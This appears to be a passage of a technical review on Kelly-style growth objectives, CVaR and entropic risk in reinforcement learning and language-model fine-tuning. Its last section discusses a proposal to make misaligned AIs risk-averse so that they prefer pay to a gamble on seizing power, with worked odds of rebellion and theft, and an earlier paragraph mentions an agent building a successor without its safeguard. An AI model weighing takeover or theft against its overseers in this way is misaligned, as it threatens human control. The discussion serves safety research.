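To estimate v, the algorithm records one run, plots the logarithm of each squared change against the return at that moment, fits a smooth curve and exponentiates it. It then integrates the reciprocal of the square root of v to get h. For the coin toss, Baumann and colleagues estimated h once, from a run in which the agent staked everything. For other tasks, they built the procedure into REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates its policy after each complete episode, and re-estimated h with each update.

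Re-estimating h creates a problem that did not arise in the coin-toss experiment. The formula sets the shape of h but also ties its scale to the policy's own variability, and the published pseudocode does not hold that scale fixed. If an agent staked a fraction f of its wealth and then refitted h to its own results, its score per round would be about g(f)/(0.453f), where g(f) is the true growth rate. That score is 0.055 at the Kelly stake of a quarter, 0.082 at an eighth, and approaches its maximum of 0.11 as the stake approaches zero. An agent could therefore raise its score by making its results steadier, even though its wealth would grow more slowly.

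The remaining experiments, on two standard control tasks, did test changed conditions. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Baumann and colleagues trained it on episodes of 100 steps with a pole of length 0.5, then tested it on 200 steps with a pole of length 1. In reacher, a jointed arm must bring its tip to a target, and they lengthened one link from 1 to 1.5 for the test. They plotted average returns over five runs. On cart-pole, the modified algorithm came slightly closer to the maximum of 200 than ordinary REINFORCE. On reacher, it coped with the longer link, while ordinary REINFORCE scored close to the minimum.

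The reacher result is the best evidence in this line of work that a transformed reward can help after conditions change. It is only weak evidence that growth explains the improvement, because the modified algorithm had already learned the original task better and rewards in reacher do not compound. Rescaling rewards often makes learning easier, and the paper suggests that its transformation may do this. The transformation should have had almost no effect on cart-pole. The maximum score of 200 in 200 steps suggests one point per step, in which case every squared change is 1 until the pole falls and the fitted h is a straight line.

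The paper also tested an exponential transformation on the coin toss. Transformations of this kind are used for entropic risk, an objective that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Agents trained with the cautious versions learned to stake nothing, a strategy better suited to an additive environment with occasional disasters than to one where wealth compounds.

### Adding a growth term

The transformation method needs a whole episode's returns before it can update anything. Sheng and Baumann wanted an algorithm that could learn as it went along, so they kept the usual objective and added growth as a separate term:

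(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λ × growth rate

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at 1 only growth counts. They proved that repeated updates converge to the right values if the agent knows the growth rate. They also derived the growth rate for one family of processes, in which the accumulated return grows multiplicatively with a drift μᵢ and a volatility σᵢ that depend on the current state i. If the agent spends a share dᵢ of its time in state i, the growth rate is

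Σ dᵢ (μᵢ − σᵢ²/2)

This is the biologists' mean minus half the variance, averaged over states.

The agent does not know the growth rate, so it relies on an estimate that the theory does not cover. The algorithm adds up the last N rewards and takes the N-th root of the sum, keeping the sign if the sum is negative. To get a growth factor, it would have to divide the return at the end of the N-step window by the return at the beginning and then take the N-th root. Sheng and Baumann left out the division because the ratio of two negative returns can look like growth when returns are getting worse.

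Without the division, the estimate no longer measures growth and can be higher for an agent whose return grows more slowly. If an agent's accumulated return rises from 100 to 121 in two steps, it grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, and the estimate is √21, or about 4.6. If another agent's return rises from 10,000 to 10,100 in two steps, it grows by a factor of only about 1.005 per step, but the estimate is 10.

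The estimate also shrinks large losses, whereas a geometric mean penalizes near-total losses heavily. With N = 2, a window that loses 100 points counts as −10 and a window that gains one point counts as 1, so ten one-point gains cancel a 100-point loss. Larger windows shrink big losses even more.

Baumann and colleagues report that with λ = 1 the algorithm did learn a winning policy for the coin toss. The scoring rule helps explain this result. If we score a single window of two rounds by the signed root, the best stake is about a third of wealth. That happens to be close enough to the growth-maximizing stake of a quarter for wealth to grow by 0.55% a round, compared with the maximum of 0.62%.

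Sheng and Baumann ran their main tests on lunar lander, a simple game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, with N = 2, and on cart-pole, with N = 5. They compared several values of λ with ordinary Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, using windows of the same length. Every nonzero λ gave better results than Q-learning in lunar lander, and most did in cart-pole. The paper plots the scores but doesn't give the numbers. Neither test changed the conditions after training.

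These gains do not show that the agents maximized growth. In cart-pole, each step earns 1 while the pole stays up and −1 when it drops, so rewards do not compound and a higher growth factor is not the goal. According to the paper, the lunar lander baseline used overlapping windows and the new method did not, which could account for part of the difference. Mean scores also rose along with medians, although a policy that gives up average reward for steadier growth should have a lower mean than one that maximizes expected return. The baseline therefore had not reached its own optimum, and the added term probably helped the agent learn.

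### Repeating the choice within an episode

It may be possible to change only the training episodes and leave the reward alone. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) kept plain wealth as the reward but made agents face the same choice M times in each episode, carrying their wealth over from one choice to the next.

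In their simpler task, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. A risky one halves it with probability p and doubles it otherwise. An agent that maximizes expected wealth should switch to the safe action when

0.5p + 2(1 − p) = 1.2

which gives p ≈ 0.53. One that maximizes growth should switch when

0.5^p × 2^(1 − p) = 1.2

which gives p ≈ 0.37. Between those values, the risky action has the higher expected payoff but the lower growth rate. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for each setting, using a small neural network to estimate the value of each action. With one choice per episode, the agents switched near 0.53. With repeated choices, the switching point moved quickly toward 0.37.

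The other task was to choose what fraction of wealth to invest. A win, with probability p, multiplied the invested part by 3, and a loss multiplied it by 0.2. The Kelly fraction is f* = 1.75p − 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1. Expected wealth is highest if the agent invests everything when p exceeds about 0.29 and nothing when p is lower. At p = 0.5, the Kelly rule invests 37.5% of wealth, compared with 100% under this all-or-nothing rule. Agents that made a single investment per episode came close to the all-or-nothing rule. As the number of investments per episode, M, rose from 1 to 20, agents moved toward the Kelly rule, and even a few repetitions brought them fairly close. Training one agent for all values of p also worked, but took longer and was less stable.

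These results are puzzling because repetition does not change the optimum. The reward is still wealth, so investing everything maximizes expected wealth after 20 rounds just as it does after one. Verbruggen and colleagues attribute the shift to what agents experience, since any limited sample of long episodes consists mostly of typical outcomes.

This effect can be strong. For example, when p = 0.5 and M = 20, an agent that invests everything has an expected final wealth of about 12,000 times its starting wealth, but it typically ends an episode with only 0.6% of what it started with. About 87% of the expected wealth comes from episodes with at least 18 wins, which happen about once in 5,000 episodes. Even if the agent always invested everything, the 100,000 training episodes would include only about 20 of these. The Adam optimizer also limits how far one extraordinary episode can move the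 policy.

The agents may therefore have found the Kelly rule because they estimated expected wealth badly. In the simpler task, the training procedure gave large errors less weight than the usual squared error does, which pulls value estimates away from the mean and toward the median. More episodes, or an algorithm that made better use of rare ones, could bring back the reckless policy. PPO's result also suggests this, since its wealth compounded from round to round within training episodes too, yet it learned a losing policy. A developer who wants growth would do better to put it in the objective than to rely on the agent estimating expected wealth badly.

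### Changed odds and language models

Maximizing growth under the training odds does not ensure growth under other odds. The growth-trained agent has only a little room for error. If the coin's chance of heads fell below 47.2% after training and the agent kept staking a quarter of its wealth, it would lose wealth over time, although the game remains favorable down to 44.4%. An agent that stakes everything has less room, since it needs a chance of at least 55.8% to avoid losing wealth over time.

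*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a betting benchmark, models shifting odds more realistically. It gave language-model agents a bankroll to bet on football matches in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agents had decades of past results, received new data after each match day, and were told to maximize long-term growth. Their reward was the change in the logarithm of the bankroll. They had to place at least one bet per match day, but it could be for a penny.

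The five models were among the strongest of early 2026, but all lost money on average over five runs each. Average losses ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy and only three in profit. Three of the models went bankrupt at least once, so they would tie at zero if ranked by the geometric mean of final wealth. Grady and colleagues instead compare average returns, which still separate a 52% loss from a 90% loss.

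Poor staking made the losses worse. One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function for fractional Kelly betting, never managed to use it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match. But the main cause was poor prediction. With fair odds, a Kelly bettor's growth rate is positive only if her probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, and the agents also had to overcome a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. All five models predicted the outcomes of their bets less accurately than the odds did. Most runs also had no general method for handling newly promoted teams, which the historical data barely covered. Runs that kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70% for runs that never updated them.

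These agents were instructed to maximize growth, so the benchmark does not show what training them to do so would achieve. The benchmark includes three earlier seasons for training, so a developer could test this by training one model on changes in wealth and another on changes in log wealth, then comparing them on a season that neither had seen.

Developers have since used a growth objective to train a large language model. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. For a subset of long-horizon environments, with goals such as maximizing wealth, they used a modified Kelly criterion. The pure criterion is hard to use in training because a bankrupt run has a log return of minus infinity, which would overwhelm every other run in its group. Their method instead scores run i by

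(1/β) × (Wᵢ^β / average of W^β in the group − 1)

where W is final wealth divided by starting wealth. As β approaches 0, this becomes the Kelly criterion, and at β = 1 it becomes ordinary expected wealth. Zarov and colleagues set β to 0.2582, so no run can score below −3.87. In a group of 16 runs where one goes bankrupt and the rest do equally well, the bankrupt run scores −3.87 and each of the others 0.26.

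This makes bankruptcy very bad but not infinitely bad, which avoids the absurd rankings that a single zero can produce. It also leads to larger bets than Kelly's. W^β is one of the power utilities that Samuelson used to argue against Kelly betting. In the coin toss, maximizing its average with this value of β leads to a stake of about 0.34, and wealth would grow by about 0.55% a round, a little below the maximum. It is unclear how much the objective contributed to the trained model, because the main comparisons are between whole models and between teams of different sizes.

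## Risk-sensitive and distributionally robust objectives

The Kelly criterion fixes how much risk a gambler should take once the odds are known, so Zarov and colleagues had to add a parameter to relax it. Other objectives have an adjustable degree of caution from the start. They do not require returns to compound, and they still work when returns are zero or negative.

### Three measures of caution

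Let X be the return of a run, μ its mean and σ² its variance. The mean-variance objective subtracts a penalty for unsteadiness, where a larger b means more caution:

μ − (b/2)σ²

Entropic risk averages e^(−aX), which is largest for the worst outcomes, and then converts the result back to the scale of returns:

−(1/a) ln E[e^(−aX)]

Here *a* is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2025) uses the same formula with the sign of the coefficient reversed and lists its limits. The formula approaches the ordinary mean as *a* approaches zero, the worst outcome as *a* grows, and the best outcome as *a* becomes large and negative.

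CVaR is the average return in the worst fraction c of runs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compute it as the largest value that the following expression can take as η varies:

η − E[max(η − X, 0)]/c

The best η is the return that separates the worst fraction of runs from the rest, so an algorithm can learn η along with the policy instead of sorting the runs.

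The two policies from the first section show how the measures differ. One scores 10 in nine conditions out of ten and 1 in the tenth, for a mean of 9.1 and a variance of 7.29. The other always scores 8, so every measure here gives it 8. With b = 0.2, the uneven policy's mean-variance score is 9.1 − 0.1 × 7.29 = 8.37. With a = 0.2, its entropic score is −5 ln(0.9e^(−2) + 0.1e^(−0.2)) = 7.96. With c = 0.2, its CVaR is the average over the worst fifth of its runs, half of which score 1 and half 10, which gives 5.5.

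| Objective | Uneven policy's score | Steady policy ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.10 | never |
| Mean-variance, b = 0.2 | 8.37 | if b is above 0.30 |
| Entropic risk, a = 0.2 | 7.96 | if a is above 0.19 |
| CVaR, c = 0.2 | 5.50 | if c is below 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 7.94 | always |
| Maximin | 1.00 | always |

For small deviations, entropic risk is close to μ − aσ²/2, which is the mean-variance objective with b = a. The two differ here because one return in ten is far below the rest. Unlike the other measures, mean-variance also has the defect of penalizing unusually high returns. Suppose a policy returns 8 in 99% of runs and 108 in the rest. It never does worse than the steady policy, but its variance is 99, so with b = 0.2 its mean-variance score is 9 − 9.9 = −0.9.

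### How they relate to the geometric mean

Biologists approximate the geometric mean as μ − σ²/(2μ). This is the mean-variance objective with b set to 1/μ, so log utility determines the degree of caution, which falls as wealth grows. Entropic risk keeps caution constant. In the coin-toss game, a player who applies entropic risk to her wealth after the next round should stake about 0.248/a, or 24.8 units when a = 0.01, however rich she is. If she has 100 units, this is almost exactly the Kelly stake of 25, but if she has 10,000, the Kelly stake is 2,500 and hers is still 24.8. Constant caution makes sense if gains add up and stay about the same size, but it slows growth if they compound.

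Entropic risk can also be applied to the logarithm of a growth factor R. After converting back from logarithms, the result is

(E[R^(−a)])^(−1/a)

which is the geometric mean in the limit a = 0, the harmonic mean at a = 1 and the arithmetic mean at a = −1. Several of the bettors in earlier sections belong to this family. The cautious one who valued wealth w at −1/w has a = 1, and the training method of Zarov and colleagues has a = −0.2582. A developer whose returns compound can therefore keep Kelly's scaling with wealth and still choose how cautious to be.

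CVaR is less closely related to the geometric mean, because it depends only on the worst fraction c of outcomes. Two policies with the same worst fifth of outcomes have the same CVaR at c = 0.2, even if one does far better in all other runs. The geometric mean depends on every outcome and is very sensitive to those near zero.

The measures also respond differently to shifting and rescaling returns. Adding a fixed bonus to every run can reverse a ranking by the geometric mean, but not by CVaR, mean-variance or entropic risk. Multiplying every return by ten doesn't affect rankings by CVaR or the geometric mean, but it can reverse rankings by mean-variance and entropic risk unless the developer also divides b and a by ten.

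### Caution as doubt about the odds

So far, caution has meant disliking bad outcomes whose probabilities are known. Mathematically, it can equally mean distrusting the probabilities. To show this, we need a measure of how far one set of odds is from another. Let pᵢ be the probability of condition i in training and rᵢ its probability under some other odds. The Kullback-Leibler distance from the training odds is

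D(r‖p) = Σ rᵢ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ)

D(r‖p) is zero if r and p are the same, grows as r puts more weight on conditions that are rare under p, and is infinite if r gives positive probability to a condition that has zero probability under p. D(r‖p) and D(p‖r) usually differ, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

Now imagine an adversary who chooses r to make the policy's expected return as low as possible but has to pay D(r‖p)/a for departing from the training odds. Let r* be the odds proportional to pᵢe^(−aXᵢ), where Xᵢ is the return in condition i. Substituting the definitions gives

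E_r[X] + D(r‖p)/a = −(1/a) ln E_p[e^(−aX)] + D(r‖r*)/a

The last term is never negative and is zero only if r = r*, so the adversary's best result equals the policy's entropic risk. For the uneven policy with a = 0.2, the adversary raises the probability of the bad condition from 10% to 40%. The expected return falls to 6.38 and the penalty is 1.57. Their sum matches the 7.96 in the table, up to rounding.

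Under any deployment distribution r, the policy's expected return is therefore at least its entropic score minus D(r‖p)/a. Maximizing the entropic score raises this lower bound for every r at once.

CVaR equals the lowest expected return that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the conditions, provided that no condition becomes more than 1/c times as likely as in training. With c = 0.2, the adversary can raise the bad condition's probability from 10% to 50%, which gives the uneven policy an expected return of 5.5. A developer who believes that no condition will be more than five times as common in deployment as in training can therefore set c to 0.2.

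The geometric mean G also has a form of this kind, with the Kullback-Leibler distance reversed and a price that multiplies the expected return:

G = the minimum over r of E_r[X] × e^(D(p‖r))

This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. For the uneven policy, the bad condition has a probability of 53% under the minimizing odds. Kelly betting therefore also protects against a limited error in the odds, but the bettor cannot choose the penalty on that error.

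Reweighting doesn't help with conditions that never occur in training, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. If a share q of training levels expose a proxy goal, CVaR over the worst fraction c of runs can raise the weight of those levels to at most q/c. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, q was zero because the coin was always at the end of the level during training. If the coin had been elsewhere in one level in 10,000, training on the worst tenth of runs would have raised the weight of those levels to at most one in 1,000.

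### Planning for the worst case

As c approaches zero or a grows without limit, the adversary can pick any condition that occurs in training, and both objectives become maximin. Robust Markov decision processes extend this idea to tasks with many steps. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies a set of states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. In the robust version, the designer knows only that these probabilities lie within an uncertainty set, and seeks the policy with the highest expected return under the worst probabilities in the set.

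This problem is computationally hard in general but manageable if the set is rectangular, meaning the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. The value of a state can then be calculated from the values of the states that may follow it. For each action, we find the allowed probabilities that give the lowest sum of immediate reward and expected later value, then choose the action whose lowest sum is highest.

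Rectangular sets are usually criticized for making agents too cautious, because they allow the worst case to occur in every state at once. Suppose a robot must cross ten rooms, and one unknown room has a hazard that destroys the robot 20% of the time. The robot's chance of surviving is 80%. A rectangular set can only specify that the risk in each room is between 0 and 20%. The adversary then puts the hazard in all ten rooms, and the calculated chance of survival falls to 0.8¹⁰, about 11%. Specifying that only one room has the hazard would remove the error, but the set would lose the rectangularity that made the calculation easy.

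Maximin also cannot rank policies if they all get the lowest possible score in some condition. For example, if every policy scores zero when the power fails, they all have the same worst case. Minimax regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret in that condition, so the choice depends on the other conditions.

### Faults in practice

A policy that has the best CVaR at the outset may no longer have it partway through. Suppose a delivery robot finds the road clear on half of its days and earns 10. On the other half, the road is blocked, and the robot must choose between a detour worth 4 and a shortcut that is equally likely to earn 10 or 2. Let c be one half. Before the robot sets out, a plan to take the detour has a CVaR of 4, since the worst half of days are those with a blocked road. A plan to take the shortcut has a CVaR of 6, because the worst half then contains equal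 numbers of 2s and 10s. But once the robot finds the road blocked, the shortcut's CVaR is 2 and the detour's is still 4, so the robot switches to the detour.

Mean-variance objectives can cause similar reversals. Entropic risk does not, as long as rewards add up over time, because e^(−a(X+Y)) = e^(−aX) · e^(−aY), so rewards already earned do not affect later comparisons. A designer can make CVaR consistent by applying it afresh at every step, but the caution then compounds. With c at one half, the adversary can double the probability of some events at each step, so over ten steps it can make some sequences of events 1,024 times as likely as they really are.

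Training on the worst runs also wastes data. With c = 0.05, only five runs in a batch of 100 contribute to an update, and the discarded runs include successes the agent could have learned from. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, therefore begin with full batches and gradually drop the better runs until only the chosen fraction remains. Entropic risk uses every run but weights them unevenly. With a = 1, a run that scores 1 has about 8,100 times the weight of a run that scores 10. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, report that this makes training updates noisy and numerically unstable, which had restricted earlier methods to simple tasks. Their algorithm avoids representing the exponentials directly and learned cautious policies reliably in simulated robot-control tasks.

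The remaining difficulty is choosing the risk level. Liu and colleagues show how much can depend on it. They trained a very small language model, with 70 million parameters, at several values of c. One task was to avoid harmful answers and another was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. Separate models scored the outputs, with higher scores being better:

| Trained on | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
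|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On harmlessness, the more cautious training gave better results by both measures, with no visible trade-off. The film review results suggest a trade-off, but the difference of 0.10 in the last column is smaller than the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input, so users can set it after training. At risk levels not used in its training, it nearly matched models trained specifically for those levels, scoring 8.54 on the worst fifth of the harmlessness test, compared with 8.58 for those models.

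### Language models trained on bad outcomes

Chaudhary and colleagues compared CVaR with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that score well with a learned model of human preferences. They trained GPT-2, a small model, to complete film reviews positively. For the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after CVaR training. CVaR training made the model slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews. A larger model, GPT-J, showed a smaller gain, from −1.51 to −1.11. These differences are only suggestive, because the GPT-2 scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between three training runs and GPT-J had just one run.

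Liu and colleagues apply CVaR within each prompt, taking the worst answers and then averaging over prompts, which guards against unlucky answers but gives hard prompts no extra weight. Chaudhary and colleagues apply it across the batch, taking the worst runs whatever the prompt, so their method also concentrates on hard prompts.

This distinction explains an apparent contradiction in work on mathematical reasoning, where objectives described as risk-averse and risk-seeking have both improved results. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave extra weight to the worst fifth of outcomes and ignored the best fifth. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, it scored questions in bundles of five to obtain a range of outcomes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO, a standard algorithm that rates each answer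 relative to others for the same question. Part of this gain comes from a small number of problems, since the 13-point improvements on two 30-question competition papers amount to four more correct answers on each. A risk-seeking version of the method stopped improving earlier.

Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, used the exponential objective in its risk-seeking direction, which favors the best answers. Compared with GRPO, this raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds by about four percentage points on average, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same or improved. But they applied the objective to the answers within each question. If the model solves a question with probability p, and β is the strength of risk-seeking, the question contributes

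(1/β) ln(1 + p(e^β − 1))

This function rises steeply when p is small and flattens as p approaches one. With β = 2, the recommended setting, a small increase in p is worth about four times as much on a question the model solves 10% of the time as on one it solves 90% of the time. Favoring lucky answers to individual questions therefore makes the objective risk-averse across questions.

If β is very large, the ratio in this example approaches nine, as it would with a logarithm of p. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *CurveRL* that, as β rises from zero, the direction of training changes from the one that increases the average success rate to the one that increases the average logarithm of the success rate. This average logarithm is the logarithm of the geometric mean success rate across questions.

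*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models on an approximation to this objective. The change to the algorithm is small. For each question, it averages the learning signal over the successful attempts instead of over all attempts. With N attempts, this replaces ln p by the first N terms of its series:

−[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)^N/N]

The shortened series also prevents one unsolved question from making the whole objective minus infinity. With eight attempts, a question that the model never solves scores −2.72. When a perfect checker could pick out correct answers, the method matched GRPO's performance with up to 20 times fewer attempts.

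Sun and colleagues ran their own comparison on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the method based on ln p succeeded on 16.9% of single attempts, against 16.1% for GRPO. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts was 37.7%, compared with 32.6% for GRPO and 33.8% for the untrained model. Sun and colleagues' own method, which weights questions by how their success rates rank among recent questions, reached 17.1% and 39.9% on the same two measures. GRPO is an imperfect stand-in for average-case training because it already gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. All these tests also used problems similar to those used in training, so they show that a geometric objective is practical but not that it protects against changed conditions.

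### Caution in unfamiliar conditions

An agent can apply CVaR to its own uncertainty about what is rewarded, rather than to the frequency of bad outcomes. This gives it a reason to be cautious in conditions it never encountered in training. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) first train many neural networks to predict rewards from the same data. The networks' predictions are similar on familiar inputs but may differ on new ones. The algorithm then repeatedly samples N of the networks and improves the policy against the average of the k least favorable predictions, which approximates CVaR at k/N.

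In the main test, an agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly, nothing for a mistake, or a guaranteed 0.25 for asking for help. After training, the agents were shown pictures of clothing and handwritten letters. An agent that relied on a single network's predictions asked for help with about 2% of the clothing and 1% of the letters, on average across the networks. An agent that planned against the worst of 20 predictions for each image asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. The letters it didn't ask about were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o and s. On familiar digits, it asked for help less than 2% of the time.

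The effect was much weaker when the agent had to choose one policy for a whole set of new images, with help requests falling to 29% for clothing and at most 6% for letters. A prediction then counted as unfavorable only if it was unfavorable on average over the set, so doubts about individual images partly canceled out. Caution also depended on the agent having learned from experience that asking for help is reliably rewarded. Agents trained on 1% of the data, with some noise in the rewards, had not learned this, and planning for bad predictions did not make them ask more.

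In a simple driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road in training but on the road in the test. Cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, while the others almost always drove at full speed. The method has so far worked only in small environments where the agent knows how its actions change the state. It also depends on the networks disagreeing. If every network had learned that running right earns the reward in the coin game, they would still agree after the coin moved.

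*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a theoretical agent that is cautious about anything new. The agent considers every computable explanation of its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Its experience can never rule out the hypothesis that rewards will stay normal until some new event occurs and then be −L forever. Whenever the agent's expected future reward, averaged over time, falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 1,999, a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this, even if the agent otherwise expects the highest possible reward. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from its example.

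This agent maximizes an ordinary expected value, and its caution comes entirely from the odds it assigns. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor at nearly every step. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own policy will never cause an event that a short computer program can recognize unless a mentor has caused it first.

The size of L is a serious problem because the required value doubles with each additional bit in the program that recognizes the event. A 100-bit description needs an L above 10³⁰. The bound on how often the mentor must step in for safety grows in proportion to L, so at that size it would allow the mentor to be in control throughout any realistic lifetime. The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and nobody has tested an approximation. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it would avoid beneficial novelties, including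 any achievement beyond its mentors' abilities, along with harmful ones. The agent might also build a successor that lacks the safeguard and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

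## Risk-averse AI agents as a safety measure

Risk aversion can also make a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, less dangerous. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes that developers make AIs risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power, and then pay them for their work. A misaligned AI would then prefer a modest but likely payment to a gamble on seizing power.

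This differs from performing well under changed conditions. CVaR and entropic risk apply to an agent's return, so they discourage bad performance, whereas Thornley and MacAskill want the agent to be cautious about what it gains for itself. A delivery robot with that caution might still drop parcels whenever the floor was wet. One trained on CVaR might never drop a parcel but still risk everything on a takeover if it got the chance.

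### The price of cooperation

Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, only an offer of more than half the universe would persuade it to cooperate. Developers would not want to give up that much, and the AI would have little reason to believe them if they offered.

The price is far lower if extra resources matter less and less to the AI. Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

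u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and a sets the degree of caution, as in entropic risk. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and stays below 1 however large w is. In the main example a is 0.01, so $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $500 has a utility of 0.993, and any wealth beyond $500 adds less than 0.01.

Let a failed rebellion leave the AI with nothing, and suppose it gives the developers only a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay x dollars. Rebelling has an expected utility of about 0.5, and cooperating has one of 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)). The AI prefers to cooperate if x is about $394. In general, if p is the AI's probability of receiving the payment and s its probability of a successful rebellion, the offer must exceed

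(1/a) ln(p/(p − s))

With p at 90% and s at 50%, that is $81. If p is no higher than s, no offer is enough.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, partly to allow for error and partly because future AIs may deserve moral consideration. They would also pay every running copy separately, since copies may not care about each other's money.

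More risk aversion can make an AI less safe. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if its risk-aversion parameter a is 0.01, but steals if a is above about 0.07. Much less risk aversion could also work, but the AI would need a larger offer. With a = 0.000001, the necessary offer is about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which may be affordable if the AI's work is valuable enough.

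### Why not a logarithm?

An agent that follows Kelly's rule also values each extra dollar less than the last, so log utility might seem to offer similar protection. Direct calculation shows that it often doesn't. Suppose a rebellion has even odds and success brings a total of 10¹⁵ dollars. The table gives the certain total that would be exactly as good to the agent as rebelling:

| Wealth after a failed rebellion | Log utility | CARA, a = 0.01 |
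|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $69 |
| $1 | $32 million | $70 |
| $1,000 | $1 billion | $1,069 |
| $1 million | $32 billion | $1,000,069 |

The figures for log utility are geometric means, such as √(10³ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁹. A CARA agent always needs $69 more than failure would leave it. An agent with log utility would accept any certain sum if failure left it with nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But if it had even one dollar that the developers could not seize, it would require $32 million. Log utility gives better protection when success is unlikely. With $1,000 left after failure and a 1% chance of success, an agent with log utility needs only about $318 more.

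Log utility also cannot rank cooperating against rebelling in the example of the 51% promise. Cooperating carries a 49% chance of ending with nothing and rebelling carries a 50% chance, so both have an expected log utility of minus infinity.

Thornley and MacAskill do not discuss log utility separately, but they reject the family it belongs to, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), under which attitudes to risk depend on the share of wealth at stake. One of their reasons is that CARA utility is always bounded above, whereas an agent with unbounded utility will rebel for a large enough prize. This is a good reason to reject log utility, which is unbounded. If the prize were a hundred times larger, the prices in the log column would rise tenfold wherever failure left something, while the CARA prices would not change. But the argument does not rule out every CRRA utility function. The cautious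 bettor who valued wealth w at −1/w also has CRRA, and her utility is bounded above. With $1,000 left after failure, she would accept a certain total of $2,000 rather than rebel.

More generally, CRRA agents become bolder as they get richer, while CARA agents do not. For example, if the bettor whose utility is −1/w would still have $1 million after failing, she would have to be offered another $1 million to turn down the gamble.

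CARA is also easier to teach, because a trainer can tell which choice is right without knowing how rich the AI believes it is. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $38 to a CARA agent with a = 0.01, so the agent should take a guaranteed $40 instead, whatever its savings. An agent with log utility should take the $40 if it has less than $80 and gamble if it has more.

They also argue that a sophisticated AI would have no reason to abandon CARA. Many risk-averse agents would refuse one favorable gamble but accept a thousand independent ones, because the total varies less relative to its average. Copies of such an agent might therefore agree to gamble together. Under CARA, the values of independent gambles add up. A thousand of those coin flips are worth about $38,000 to a CARA agent, although they pay $50,000 on average. With log utility, they would be worth close to $50,000.

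### Training with small sums

Developers cannot safely let an AI practice on real opportunities to seize power, so they would have to train it with small sums. Thornley and MacAskill suggest offering it real lotteries, such as a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, and letting it spend its winnings, subject to some vetting. CARA agents are almost indifferent to risk when the sums are small. With a = 0.01, the lottery is worth $4.88 to the agent, so the right choice is to gamble.

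That makes the milder version of the proposal hard to teach. With a = 0.000001, an even chance of $100 is worth only about a tenth of a cent less than $50, so the desired AI would make almost the same choices as a risk-neutral one in small lotteries. An AI this cautious would be safe enough to pay, but affordable training could hardly produce it.

Their other method adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers choose each payment so that the AI's utility rises in proportion to its reward, which means the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected CARA utility. If a is 0.01 and each success is to add 0.1 to utility, the first success earns about $11, the fifth $18 and the ninth $69. A tenth would require an infinite payment, so developers must limit the rewards or scale them down.

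This match is convenient because developers can train for ability and caution together. It is also a weakness, because an AI that ignored the money and cared only about succeeding at its tasks would behave in exactly the same way. The rewards alone therefore give an AI no reason to become risk-averse about money.

### From $100 to astronomical stakes

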